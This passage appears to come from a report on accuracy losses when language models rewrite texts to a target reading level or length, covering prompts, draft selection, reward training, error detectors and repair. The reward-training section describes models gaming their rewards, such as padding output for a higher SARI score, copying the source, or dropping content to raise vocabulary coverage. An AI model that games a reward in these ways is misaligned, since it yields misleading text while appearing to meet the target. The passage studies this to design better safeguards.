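Comparing meanings instead of exact words doesn't solve the problem. Vendeville and colleagues tested BERTScore on their 2,659 labelled sentences, measuring how often a randomly chosen error-free sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. The result was 0.23, while guessing would give 0.5. This would mean that faulty sentences usually scored higher than correct ones, which is odd enough to suggest that the scale may have been reversed. Either way, the result doesn't support using BERTScore to count errors.

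### How to test a tighter target

A hospital might want to know whether asking for sixth-grade leaflets produces more errors than asking for ninth-grade ones. A fair test would use the same source texts for both, say 100 leaflets, and change only the grade in the prompt. Adding a third-grade version would show whether any effect keeps growing at lower grades. Rewording the leaflets at their original reading level would show how many errors come from rewriting itself.

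The model should rewrite each leaflet at every reading level both with and without a word limit, so that the effect of reading level can be separated from that of length. Models give different answers to the same prompt, so it helps to generate several rewrites per leaflet. These rewrites still count as one leaflet in the statistics because they are not independent tests.

Before anyone reads the rewrites, two people should list the claims in each leaflet and mark the essential ones, so that recall has the same denominator for every version of a leaflet. Annotators should receive the versions in random order, without seeing the requested grade, and each should label a similar number from every level. Otherwise, differences between annotators could look like differences between grade levels. For this reason, Ondov and colleagues warn against comparing accuracy across the two years of their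 contest.

The comparison should be made leaflet by leaflet. For a yes-or-no result, such as whether a rewrite contains a serious error, Xie and colleagues used the exact McNemar test. It leaves out sources where both versions have an error or neither does, and gives the probability that coin tosses would split the rest at least as unevenly. In the consent forms, 19 pairs differed on hallucinations, and in all of them only the model's version had one, which would almost never happen by chance. For omissions, the reported result fits a split of 14 to 6, which gives a probability of about 12 percent. If 20 of the hospital's leaflets had a serious error in only one version, and it was the sixth-grade version in 15 of them, the probability would be 4 percent.

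A result of zero errors also needs caution. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* texts contains an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by *n*, which is 5 percent for 60 leaflets.

The results should show how well the model met the target next to the errors. A model that ignores a request for sixth-grade text may make few mistakes because it changed very little. These figures are invented:

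| | Ninth grade requested | Sixth grade requested |
|---|---|---|
| Average measured grade | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| Rewrites within one grade of the target | 91 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Claims per rewrite | 20 | 15 |
| Unsupported claims per rewrite | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Claim precision | 95% | 94% |
| Recall of essential claims | 90% | 70% |

The sixth-grade leaflets have slightly fewer errors per text but slightly lower precision. The loss of essential claims, which triples from 10 to 30 percent, matters more than either difference. More than a third of the sixth-grade leaflets also missed their target reading level, so the losses could be greater in text that is really at that level. Dropping those leaflets would not settle this, because the ones that reached sixth grade may have had the easiest sources. The hospital should report the results for all 100, then compare the two versions of the leaflets that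 met both targets.

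## Producing a rewrite with fewer errors

In the invented results for the hospital's leaflets, asking for a sixth-grade reading level instead of a ninth-grade one tripled the loss of essential claims. The hospital could try to prevent such losses while the model is writing. Improving the prompt is the cheapest way. Generating several drafts and keeping the best costs a little more, and training a model for the task costs the most.

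Fewer errors only count as an improvement if the rewrites still reach the target, since a model that copies the source makes none.

### Prompts

Asking the model to be accurate is not much of a safeguard. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked for one type of distortion, conclusions broader than those in the source. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most models overgeneralised, and DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though the newest tested date from early 2025.

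An instruction to be accurate doesn't specify which details matter. A summary can leave out the participants' age even if every word in it comes from the source. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word. That should make the output more consistent, but the model will still regularly omit the participants' age if the most likely summary omits it.

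A more specific prompt can name the details. For the invented drug trial, it might look like this:

> Rewrite the text below for adult patients, at about a sixth-grade reading level and in at most 60 words. Keep these points: the drug lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo; the trial did not study strokes. If you explain "placebo", use this wording: "a dummy pill with no drug in it". Add no other facts. If you can't keep both points within these limits, keep the points and exceed the limits.

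The evidence for these instructions is mostly indirect. The source should be in the prompt for every revision, not just the first. Belem and colleagues' repeated paraphrases show how far the meaning can drift, but not how much of that drift would be prevented by including the source.

It makes sense to list the numbers, names and hedges that must survive, because a general ban on omissions seems too weak. In *Right at My Level*, Jeong, Park and Yu (2026) told models "Do not skip, shorten, or omit any part of the text" when simplifying Wikipedia articles for language learners. At the two easiest English levels, GPT-5.2 still scored 70 out of 100 on an automatic measure of preserved meaning. A small entailment model produced that score and may have lowered it by rejecting some good paraphrases.

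A model given approved definitions doesn't have to make up its own. A clinic can write one explanation of "placebo", have a doctor check it and use it in every leaflet. Only pointing out the hard words helps less. Papandreou, Bakker and Kamps (2025), in *Medical Text Simplification*, found that highlighting jargon in the prompt did not consistently improve simplified medical texts. When it did help, the text often became harder to read, and people judged that a simple prompt could work as well. They did not test ready-made definitions.

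Letting the model miss the target reading level or length is the least familiar of these measures. The argument for it comes from Niimi's experiment with reference lists, in which models that were not allowed to decline or leave fields blank made up details. That was a different task, and Niimi did not test what happens when models are allowed to do either. Still, the permission has little downside, because a slightly high reading level is much easier to detect than a changed diagnosis.

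Models often miss hard targets even without permission. Jeong and colleagues' prompt demanded that every word except names be at or below the requested level. They measured success as vocabulary coverage:

coverage = content words at or below the target level ÷ all content words

The count leaves out names and very common words such as "the", and a word that isn't in the level lists counts as too hard. In the original articles, an average of 20.2 percent of the counted words were easy enough for A1, the beginner level. GPT-5.2's rewrites raised this to 45.1 percent, so more than half of their counted words were still too hard for a beginner. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 49.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 39.3 percent. Results were worse in Japanese, Korean and Chinese. In Korean, the models averaged 29.8 percent at the easiest level, only ten points above the originals.

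These figures come from one prompt, and it may have been a poor one for beginners. It required the models to keep the number and structure of the sentences, which ruled out splitting long ones, and to add no explanations. The models also ran without reasoning. The figures can't be compared with research on language learning that found readers need to know 95 to 98 percent of words to read fluently, because that research counts common words too.

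### Choosing among several drafts

A model usually gives a different answer each time, so a second draft may avoid an error in the first. Suppose 60 percent of drafts reach the right reading level and 70 percent have no serious error. If the two are unrelated, 42 percent of drafts meet both conditions, and the chance that at least one of five drafts does is 1 − 0.58⁵, or 93 percent. Real results will be worse, because drafts by one model tend to share mistakes, and someone still has to identify which draft meets both conditions.

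Several teams in the 2025 TSAR contest worked this way. Alva-Manchego and colleagues received 48 submissions, with methods that included revising a draft repeatedly, having several models work together and using a judge model. Hayakawa, Khallaf and colleagues generated varied simplifications of each paragraph and filtered them by CEFR level (*UoL-UPF at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Miyata, Horiguchi and colleagues simplified repeatedly to produce candidates, then ranked them by readability and similarity in meaning (*EhiMeNLP at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Another team gave Llama 3.1 8B eleven different prompts and chose among the resulting texts by vote. The team finished sixth of 20, and its system came 13th among all submissions.

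That is a respectable result for a small model, but it doesn't show how much the vote contributed, because the teams also used different models and prompts. The contest scored similarity in meaning and did not count unsupported or missing claims.

When a program chooses among several drafts, it is safer to first discard those outside an acceptable reading level, say fifth to seventh grade, and then pick the one that keeps the most essential claims and adds the fewest unsupported ones. If no draft is left, the target may be too tight for the source. A program that simply picks the easiest draft may well pick the one that lost the most content, and a program that picks the draft most similar to the source will favour one that barely changed it. Averaging the two scores only partly solves this, because a very good reading-level score can offset a change in meaning.

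### Training on examples marked with a level or length

Training is worth considering when an organisation has to produce thousands of rewrites or can't send its texts to an outside company. The simplest method uses control tokens, which are short markers for the target reading level or length. In *Taming CATS*, Hubarava and Gao (2026) trained open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of original and simplified texts. A program calculated the Flesch-Kincaid grade of each human-written simplification and put a marker with that grade in front of it. The model learned to associate each marker with text at that grade, so a user could later request grade 4 text by supplying the grade 4 marker. For length, the marker gave a compression ratio. Each model learned to control either reading level or length, so this method does not yet handle a request for both.

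| Source of the texts | Average miss, grade | Average miss, compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Public administration, single sentences | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Medicine, single sentences | 2.3 | 0.19 |
| Wikipedia, single sentences | 2.2 | 0.12 |
| News, whole articles | 2.4 | 0.27 |

*Results for Qwen3 8B after training. The ratio counts characters.*

Hubarava and Gao conclude that the models learned readability more consistently than length. The miss of only 0.04 for length on the administrative texts in the table doesn't contradict this, because in the three collections of single sentences, the human simplifications are about as long as the originals, so a model can score well by never changing the length. Length varies more in the news articles, where the miss of 0.27 is serious. With a target of half the source's length, a typical output would be about three-quarters or one-quarter as long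 as the source.

Hubarava and Gao attribute the weak results for length to training data that varied too little in length, and they warn against comparing errors measured on different scales. The results therefore don't prove that length is inherently harder to control. Where length matters most, a question plan like the one in the VISTA experiment may control it better.

The study measured how well the models met the target but had no one check the output for errors. One of its examples, the source sentence "Under optimal conditions, it can destroy an entire orchard in a single growing season," shows why that matters. One model copied the sentence unchanged. Others dropped "Under optimal conditions", which made it easier to read but presented a worst case as something that could happen in any year. Two outputs also replaced "it" with "The fungus", although the source sentence doesn't say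 what "it" is.

Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MedReadCtrl*, did have experts check for accuracy. They trained a Llama 3 model on medical and general texts with instructions that named a readability score. On two collections of medical texts to be simplified, it missed the requested grade by an average of 1.39 and 1.74 grades, compared with 1.59 and 1.91 for GPT-4. The experts scored accuracy from 1 to 5:

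| Grade requested | ReadMe: GPT-4 | ReadMe: MedReadCtrl | MTSamples: GPT-4 | MTSamples: MedReadCtrl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.35 | 4.35 |
| 8 | 4.60 | 4.90 | 4.25 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 4.20 | 4.80 | 3.80 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 4.10 | 4.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

*ReadMe and MTSamples are the two collections. MTSamples was not part of the training.*

MedReadCtrl and GPT-4 were both less accurate at grade 2 than at grade 11. The training seems to have pushed the drop in accuracy to a lower grade level, since MedReadCtrl was clearly better than GPT-4 at grade 5 and only slightly better at grade 2 on ReadMe. GPT-4 is an old model, so we can't tell much from this comparison about whether such training would still beat a good prompt to a newer one.

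The ratings may also be generous. Tran and colleagues praise this second-grade description of a spinal X-ray: "A special picture of the spine that helps doctors see inside". It leaves out the dye that goes into the space around the spinal cord, which GPT-4's version had mentioned and which a patient about to have the procedure would want to know about. The training instruction quoted in the paper may be part of the cause, because it asks for "an entailment", a text that follows from the source, and a very vague text can follow from almost any source.

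Higher target reading levels may also lead to errors. For one sentence about follow-up care, GPT-4 wrote "I will check back in three months" at every level. MedReadCtrl's second-grade version was just as brief, but its eleventh-grade version added that the appointment was to assess the patient's condition and decide on treatment changes. This detail is unsupported if the source gives no reason for the appointment, though Tran and colleagues present it as a strength. They acknowledge other errors, including a rewrite of "increasing chest pain episodes" as "he gets hurt in his chest a lot", which turns a possible sign of heart disease into an injury.

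### Training with rewards

Training on examples teaches a model to imitate human rewrites. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own rewrites, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring rewrites more likely. The model can learn any way of raising this score, called the reward, including ways nobody intended.

Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, planned to use SARI, the overlap score for simplification, as the reward. Before they started training, they found that their model sometimes failed to stop after simplifying the sentence. These overlong outputs often had higher SARI scores than the same texts cut short, because the extra text had more chances to match words in the human version. A reward based on SARI alone could therefore have taught the model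 to pad its output.

They added two penalties. Copying the source lost half a point on a scale from 0 to 1, unless the human version was also a copy. If an output was more than five words longer than the human version, they multiplied its reward by

e^(−4 × extra words ÷ words in the human version)

If the human version had 20 words, the length penalty would cut the reward by 86 percent for an output ten words longer. During training, the share of outputs that were too long fell from almost half to under 5 percent. Simplification improved only slightly. On a separate set of Catalan texts, SARI rose from 43.3 to 44.5, and only when the training examples were in English. The penalty would also discourage a model from adding useful explanations, which is acceptable here because the researchers had tried to filter those out of the test texts.

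#### Rewarding faithfulness alone

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, trained models to stick to a supplied text on any task, without targeting a reading level or length. They used 10,000 questions about short passages, which GPT-4o had written from a database of facts. Some passages contradicted common knowledge, so the model had to use the passage instead of its memory.

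The model answered each question twice, once in full sentences and once in a few words. It earned a point if the short answer was correct. To test the long answer, the program replaced the passage with that answer and asked the model the question again. If the model still got the short answer right, it earned another point. It earned a final point for using the required format.

The training improved faithfulness on tasks it did not include. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of outputs with no unsupported statement rose from 58 to 86 percent for simplified sentences and from 63 to 72 percent for news summaries. Llama 3 8B improved by 7 points on simplification and 10 on summaries.

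When Si and colleagues rewarded only the short answers, the model learned to copy pieces of the source. GPT-4o rated its output on longer tasks 23.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 with the full method. They did not report a faithfulness score for this version, because copying makes that score meaningless. The full method avoided this failure, but they did not measure whether the simplified sentences became easier to read, so its gains may not hold at a set reading level.

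#### Rewarding level alone

In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakova and Sorokin (2026) trained YandexGPT 5 Lite to write short Russian texts for learners at A1, A2 and B1. The model wrote up to seven drafts for each source and level, and a program estimated the difficulty of each draft. The researchers then paired drafts that fitted the level with drafts that didn't, and trained the model to prefer the ones that fitted. They did not consider meaning when choosing the pairs, although the prompt asked the model to preserve it.

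The trained model hit the target level for 87 percent of the test texts. At A1, training raised the share that hit the target from 9 to 100 percent for popular science texts and from 57 to 100 percent for texts for language learners. The program that estimated these levels also chose the training pairs, so the model may have learned to match the program's estimates. A human annotator who looked at grammar put 75 percent of a sample of 60 texts at the right level.

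The choice of pairs had a large effect. In an early version, the researchers always preferred the hardest draft for B1. B1 accuracy on the science texts then fell from 74 to 10 percent because the model learned to write text that was too hard.

Three native speakers rated how well the texts in the sample kept the core content, without omissions, changed facts or additions. The averages were above 4.7 out of 5 at A2 and B1 but only 3.5 at A1. One source sentence explains that land in the city was expensive, so builders put the apartment houses close together. The A2 version states that land in the city is expensive. The A1 version reads "The city is expensive", which loses the link between the price of land and the crowded houses. Another text replaces "500 photographs" with "many photos".

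The raters did not score the model's output from before the training, so some of this loss may come from the difficulty of A1 itself. But nothing in the training discouraged the model from dropping content. Sentences at A1 averaged 3.5 words, down from 17.8 in the source, which leaves little room for a reason or a condition.

### Rewarding level and meaning together

Jeong and colleagues combined the two in a method called Re-RIGHT. They trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on Wikipedia articles in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. It wrote eight rewrites for each prompt, and the training compared their rewards with one another. The total reward is

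2 × vocabulary reward + meaning reward + coherence reward

The vocabulary reward is the coverage of the rewrite minus the coverage of the source. It needs the other two rewards because a model trained on coverage alone could gain by omitting or fabricating content. Suppose a text has ten content words and six are easy enough, so its coverage is 60 percent. Deleting the four hard words raises coverage to 100 percent. Adding ten easy words instead raises it to 80 percent without removing any hard ones.

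For the meaning reward, a program matches each source sentence with the one to four sentences of the rewrite that resemble it most. An entailment model then checks whether each side follows from the other:

| Result of the check | Score |
|---|---|
| Each side follows from the other | 1 |
| Only one side follows from the other | 0.5 |
| Neither side follows from the other | 0 |

The reward is the average over the source sentences, or zero if the rewrite has fewer sentences than the source. Checking in both directions covers both additions and losses, much as claim precision and claim recall do together.

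In the drug example, rewrite A would score 0.5, because the source supports it but it leaves out details. Rewrite B would score 0 because it invents a claim about strokes. But if A also explained what a dummy pill is, a strict check would give it 0 as well. The reward therefore discourages explanations that many readers need. The check could also miss an added sentence that falls outside every match.

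For coherence, a larger model rates how natural the rewrite sounds compared with the source, on a scale that the program converts to between 0 and 1. The reward is

1 − ((1 − rating) ÷ 0.4)² − 0.05 × overlap

with the part before the overlap term never falling below zero. A rating of 0.9 gives 0.94 before the overlap term, 0.8 gives 0.75, and 0.6 or less gives nothing. The overlap is the share of too-hard words that the source and the rewrite have in common, so it penalises copying a little.

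The vocabulary reward is the main protection against copying. A copy gains no coverage, so it would score only 1.95 in total even with full marks for meaning and naturalness. Re-RIGHT's average English scores at A1 give a total of about 2.2 under the same formulas. This narrow margin suggests that the rewards need to be balanced carefully.

The results for the two easiest English levels, A1 and A2, show improvements in both vocabulary and meaning:

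| | Coverage | Meaning | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source articles | 28.9 | | |
| Qwen3 4B before training | 50.4 | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.4 | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 69.2 | 78.7 |
| Re-RIGHT | 66.9 | 78.1 | 77.0 |

In English, Re-RIGHT's lead over prompting is less impressive than it looks. Jeong and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Flash the best of the prompted models, but in their detailed results Gemma 3 12B, another open model, averaged 65.4 percent coverage at these two levels with no extra training. They don't report a meaning score for Gemma, so it may have lost more content. In the other three languages, Re-RIGHT was well ahead of every prompted model at the easiest level.

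The meaning scores also favour Re-RIGHT, because only its training rewarded that measure. No human raters checked the results. Even so, a small model improved on both measures at once, which suggests that rewriting for an easier reading level doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Re-RIGHT still fell short of the target, with coverage of 57.7 percent at A1.

### What happens without the meaning reward

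Jeong and colleagues also trained the model with one reward missing, which gives the most direct evidence of what the meaning reward does. These are averages over all four languages and every level:

| Training | Coverage | Meaning | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| All three rewards | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Without the meaning reward | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| Without the coherence reward | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

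Without the meaning reward, coverage rose by eight points, but the meaning score fell by 28, well below the untrained model's score. The coherence score did not change. Someone who checked only the vocabulary and style would have thought this version better than the full one.

This test used one 4-billion-parameter model and automatic scores, and the meaning score doesn't separate fabrication from omission. But the result is consistent with the Russian texts, which met the A1 target perfectly by the program's estimate and lost content at that level.

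A meaning reward reduces such errors without removing them. One of the articles describes how the German pharmacist Julius Neubronner took early aerial photographs by fitting pigeons with small time-delayed cameras. In Re-RIGHT's A1 version, his patent application wrongly becomes "a plan", while the A2 version keeps the word "patent". The A1 version is correct that the camera "worked after a short time", but in the B1 version, for more advanced readers, this becomes the incorrect "worked slowly".

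## Checking and correcting a rewrite before it is used

Even training that rewards faithfulness leaves some errors in, so someone has to check a rewrite before readers get it. The check has four steps:

1. Find the sentences that might be wrong and the essential claims that might be missing.
2. Compare each one with the source to confirm the error.
3. Repair the confirmed errors and leave the other sentences alone.
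4. Measure the reading level and length again.

The last step is easy to forget. Rewrite B of the invented drug trial was "The drug lowers blood pressure. This helps prevent strokes." A repaired version might be "In one trial, the drug lowered blood pressure more than a dummy pill did. The study did not check if it prevents strokes." The repair increases the length from 9 words to 23 and the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 1.9 to 3.8. The repaired version still meets a sixth-grade target but exceeds a 20-word limit.

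### How programs find suspect sentences

One person can check a single leaflet by hand, but with hundreds of leaflets, it helps if a program picks out the suspect sentences first. Marturi and Elwazzan (2025) describe three ways to do this in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*. They combined the three methods with a trained classifier for DS@GT, a Georgia Tech team in the 2025 SimpleText contest.

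The first method uses an entailment model to compare each sentence of the rewrite with the source. Many abstracts were too long to process at once, so Marturi and Elwazzan cut them into overlapping 100-word pieces and kept the highest score from any piece. As with Yang and colleagues' scoring, a faithful sentence can look unsupported if it draws on distant parts of the source. A correct explanation can also look unsupported, and a very vague sentence will usually pass.

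A similarity score compares the overall meaning of two passages, which a program represents as lists of numbers. It should catch a sentence about mental health in an abstract about enlarging images, but it is much less likely to catch an invented claim on the right topic. "The drug prevents strokes" and "The drug does not prevent strokes" share a topic, so their similarity score can be high even though they contradict each other.

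A judge model can look for several faults at once. Marturi and Elwazzan used Llama 3.3 70B to score each sentence for unsupported content, overgeneralisation, contradiction and vagueness. Their prompt included an example in which a rewrite changes the claim that social media "can spread misinformation" to a claim that it always does, and scores 0.9 out of 1 for overgeneralisation. A judge model can therefore be told to look for lost hedges, which a similarity score may miss.

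The evidence on how well judge models check rewrites is mixed. *German4All* (2025), a collection of German texts rewritten at different levels of difficulty, reports that a judge model's scores for added information correlated with human labels for hallucinations. The researchers then used the model to filter the collection. But the model seemed to be less reliable at judging whether a text's difficulty was appropriate, because it rated how hard the text was in absolute terms, so it is better to measure reading level separately.

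*DETECT* (2025), another study of simplified German, had less encouraging results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, three judge models scored 0.54 and human raters scored 0.75. The models also gave between 40 and 100 points to a group of texts that people scored below 20. Judge models also have trouble locating errors. In *Real-World Summarization*, Gemma 3 marked about half as many errors as each of two groups of people marked in the same texts. Its markings overlapped with those of the two groups about half as much as the groups' markings overlapped with each other.

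*PlainQAFact* (2025) found that existing automatic measures were not sensitive to the accuracy of explanations added to plain-language medical summaries. Its own method checks these explanations against outside material that it retrieves.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because a program that goes through the rewrite sentence by sentence doesn't check for what was left out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judge models on clinical notes with planted omissions. The best set-ups caught between 24.6 and 36.9 percent of them, with false alarm rates of 2.7 and 6.2 percent. A judge model checking a shortened leaflet faces the same difficulty, although the paper did not test constrained rewriting. A sensible precaution is to give the model a list of essential claims from the source and ask whether the rewrite states each one, so that it has specific content to look for.

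### The 2025 contest results

In the 2024 SimpleText contest, nearly half of the 36 entries regularly added whole sentences, and seven did so for at least half of the source sentences. For the 2025 contest, Vendeville and colleagues asked teams to find the "spurious" sentences in earlier entries, first without the source and then with it.

The labels came from the organisers' word-matching rule, which counts a sentence as spurious if more than 10 percent of it has no match in the source. By that rule, 3,033 of the 3,379 test sentences with a source (89.8 percent) were spurious.

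The main score was F1, which combines precision (here, the share of flagged sentences that are spurious) with recall (the share of spurious sentences that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program that flags every sentence has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.898, so its F1 is about 0.95. A detector must score higher than that to show any skill by this measure.

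Without the source, no detector clearly did better than flagging every sentence as spurious. The top scores were all about 0.95, and flagging everything would also have scored 0.95. *SINAI in SimpleText CLEF 2025* (Collado-Montañez, Ortiz-Zambrano and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the top entries, which applied two simple rules, one of them for one-word sentences, and flagged everything else. The organisers concluded that detectors can find spurious sentences with high accuracy even without the source. They acknowledged that the high share of spurious sentences may partly explain the high scores, but it could explain them almost entirely.

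Some detectors did better when they had the source:

| Detector | F1 | Spurious sentences flagged | Other sentences passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.95 | 100% | 0% |
| AIIRLab, model trained on the contest data | 0.99 | 99% | 91% |
| SINAI, rules including a search for copied text | 0.98 | 95% | over 99% |
| DS@GT, classifier trained on the rewrites alone | 0.95 | 98% | 32% |
| DS@GT, judge model | 0.84 | 76% | 60% |
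| DS@GT, entailment model | 0.46 | 31% | 75% |

*The last column is calculated from the reported recall and AUROC, which for yes-or-no answers is the average of the last two columns. It is accurate to within about two percentage points.*

The first two teams clearly beat the program that flags everything, but their detectors may mostly have learned to recognise copying. Collado-Montañez and colleagues looked at the 1,399 training sentences not labelled spurious and found that 790 appeared in the source word for word or nearly so, and another 244 were just a full stop. Together these make up 74 percent of the group. Simplifying a text means rewording it, so a detector trained on these labels would probably flag most of a good rewrite.

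Human annotators found no error in 31 percent of the contest sentences they labelled, about three times the share that the word-matching rule marked as error-free.

The labels may also understate the accuracy of the entailment and judge models. If a model correctly decides that a paraphrase follows from the source, the contest counts its answer as a mistake. DS@GT's judge model passed 60 percent of the sentences that the rule labeled clean but scored well below the program that flags everything. The results can't show how often it was right about the paraphrases.

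In *AIIRLab Systems for CLEF 2025 SimpleText* (Largey, Wu and Mansouri, 2025), a majority vote among three small language models scored an F1 of 0.00. Its accuracy was 0.10, the same as a program would get by never flagging anything. This result probably reflects a fault in the set-up.

The 2026 contest used new error categories, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. The best team scored 0.82 for detecting errors at document level. Condrey, whose team came second, trained an entailment model on 350,000 labelled pairs. The model scored 0.92 on the development data but 0.81 on the final test, so anyone planning to use a detector should first try it on a sample of their own texts.

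Condrey also found that errors tended to occur towards the end of a text and to continue once they had started. A checker who finds one added sentence should read the next few sentences with extra care. Condrey's program searched for more than 40 signs of text that doesn't belong in a rewrite, such as "As an AI" or "hope this helps". This search needs no language model and would catch some of the most embarrassing mistakes.

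### Identifying the type of error

A second task in the 2025 contest was to identify which of the 14 error types each sentence contained. Human annotators had supplied the labels for this test, so it avoids the problem with word matching. The detectors did much worse:

| What the detector had to identify | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Sentences with no error | 0.76 |
| Fluency errors | 0.32 |
| Alignment errors, such as stray text | 0.47 |
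| Information errors, including hallucinations | 0.30 |
| Simplification errors, including omissions | 0.37 |

Even the score of 0.76 is less impressive than it looks, because 0.404 is a fairer baseline than zero. Seven of the listed entries scored exactly 0.404 for sentences with no error, probably because they gave the same answer every time.

Vendeville and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low scores. Some error types overlap, and others are rare. The teams trained their detectors on artificial errors, but the detectors had to find real ones. The human annotators also often disagreed, and a program can't reliably reproduce labels that people apply inconsistently.

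In the 2026 contest, which had only five error types, the best accuracy was 83 percent. But most sentences had no error, so a program could get many answers right without recognising any of the types.

The organisers recommend using a program to filter out the error-free sentences and having people judge a sample of the rest. This is a reasonable way to compare systems. But for a leaflet that patients will use, someone should read every flagged sentence and some of those that passed, because the filter will miss errors.

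### Having a model repair the text

Marturi and Elwazzan also used Llama 3.3 70B to correct simplified texts. They gave it the source and the simplified version, and asked it to remove contradictions and invented content, or to return the text unchanged if nothing was wrong. They tried this on two sets of model-written simplifications, one made by summarising each abstract and then simplifying the summary, and the other by simplifying sentence by sentence from a plan.

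| | Summary first: before | Summary first: after | From a plan: before | From a plan: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 9.56 | 12.74 | 7.77 | 12.87 |
| Compression ratio | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| BLEU | 7.63 | 15.00 | 10.43 | 18.27 |
| SARI | 40.32 | 41.25 | 42.33 | 37.33 |

*Results for 37 abstracts. "After" is the version that the model corrected against the source.*

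The corrections raised the reading level by three grades in one case and five in the other. On a larger set of 217 abstracts, they raised the texts written from a plan from grade 7.82 to 12.96. This undid nearly all of the simplification, since the original abstracts were at grade 13.29. The human-written lay summaries were at grade 11.28.

Marturi and Elwazzan conclude that the corrected texts are more accurate but often more complex. The table clearly shows the added complexity. Their evidence for accuracy is higher BLEU scores and more wording shared with the source, but both can rise when a model restores the original sentences. They report no human count of errors before and after correction.

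Vendeville and colleagues counted added sentences automatically, by looking for text that continued after the rewrite had covered the whole source. After correction, cases fell slightly for the first method, from 538 to 504 of 666 documents, but more than doubled for the second, from 206 to 477 of 9,160 source sentences. The count is approximate and the reason for the increase is unclear, but the result doesn't support the idea that the second method's rewrites became more faithful.

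The loss of readability is less surprising, because the correction prompt didn't mention a reading level, length or audience, or identify which sentences were wrong. A safer prompt would include one confirmed error, the relevant source passage, the original target, and an instruction to change only the sentence containing the error. Marturi and Elwazzan did not test this, so we don't know how much of the loss of readability it would prevent.

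Largey and colleagues at AIIRLab told Llama 3 8B to keep each sentence grounded in its source paragraph. In one version, a detector they had trained checked the simplification, and if it seemed spurious, the model generated a new one, up to five times.

| | Earlier system | New prompt | New prompt and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentences with an added sentence, out of 9,160 | 394 | 17 | 15 |
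| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 11.44 | 11.02 | 11.16 |
| Compression ratio | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

*Grades and ratios are for 37 abstracts.*

Additions nearly disappeared, and the text did not become harder to read. The repeated checks contributed almost nothing, since the new prompt alone had reduced the number to 17. Part of the drop may be due to the change of model, because the earlier system used a different Llama model that the team had trained further. The new versions were also shorter, and the team did not check whether they had lost anything important. The prompt asked the model to remove "extra data", which could easily include details a reader needs.

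### What readers and experts notice

Programs can estimate whether a rewrite matches its source, but not whether a particular reader will understand it. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to simplify expert-written summaries of research papers about language technology. To check both, people from other areas of science and engineering then compared the two versions and marked anything they found difficult.

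These readers judged the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons and simpler in 70. They most often marked strings of nouns, unexplained abbreviations and specialist terms as difficult. They were lay readers only in that they came from outside computer science, so a hospital or council would need to recruit people more like its own audience.

Computer scientists then edited 47 of the simplified summaries, with the readers' markings in front of them. One summary was about a dictionary for computer programs:

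| Original | GPT-4o-mini | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| "computational lexicon" | "computer-based dictionary" | "computational lexicon" |
| "syntactic information" | "grammar information" | "syntactic information" |
| "not suitable to use in generation directly" | "not easy to use them for creating new sentences directly" | "not directly suitable for generating new sentences" |

The correction in the last row is useful. GPT-4o-mini had described something unsuitable as merely difficult, and the expert restored the stronger claim while keeping the plainer phrase "new sentences". The first two corrections are more debatable. "Computer-based dictionary" is less precise, but it may suit a reader from another field better. Keeping the technical term and adding a short definition would make the text both precise and accessible.

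On average, expert editing raised the grade level from 12.10 to 13.00 and lowered reading ease from 48.5 to 40.9. These scores need some caution because another reported result doesn't fit the printed dictionary example. The model's versions had an average BLEU score of 0.949 out of 1 against the originals, which would mean that the model had changed very little, but the example is heavily reworded.

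More importantly, Im and Färber did not show the edited summaries to the readers, so we don't know whether the experts had restored terms that made the text too difficult again. After an expert edits a rewrite, it should be tested again with someone from the intended audience as well as with a readability formula.

Some errors still need an expert to check for them. Collado-Montañez and colleagues include an example in which GPT-4.1 simplified a medical abstract about trials of ways to help hospital staff follow stroke treatment guidelines. GPT-4.1 called these "complex treatments" and compared them with "no treatment". The abstract reports that the programmes for staff probably made little or no difference to patients' risk of death, disability or dependency. The simplified version reads as if treating a stroke makes little difference to whether the patient dies.

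An earlier sentence in the rewrite explains that the "complex treatment" was meant to help staff follow guidelines, but a worried patient could easily miss it. The passage gives the correct numbers and keeps the word "probably", and no added sentence causes the false impression. The researchers offered the text as a good example that omits no critical information. Someone who knows how stroke trials work would be much more likely to notice the problem.

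### A checking procedure

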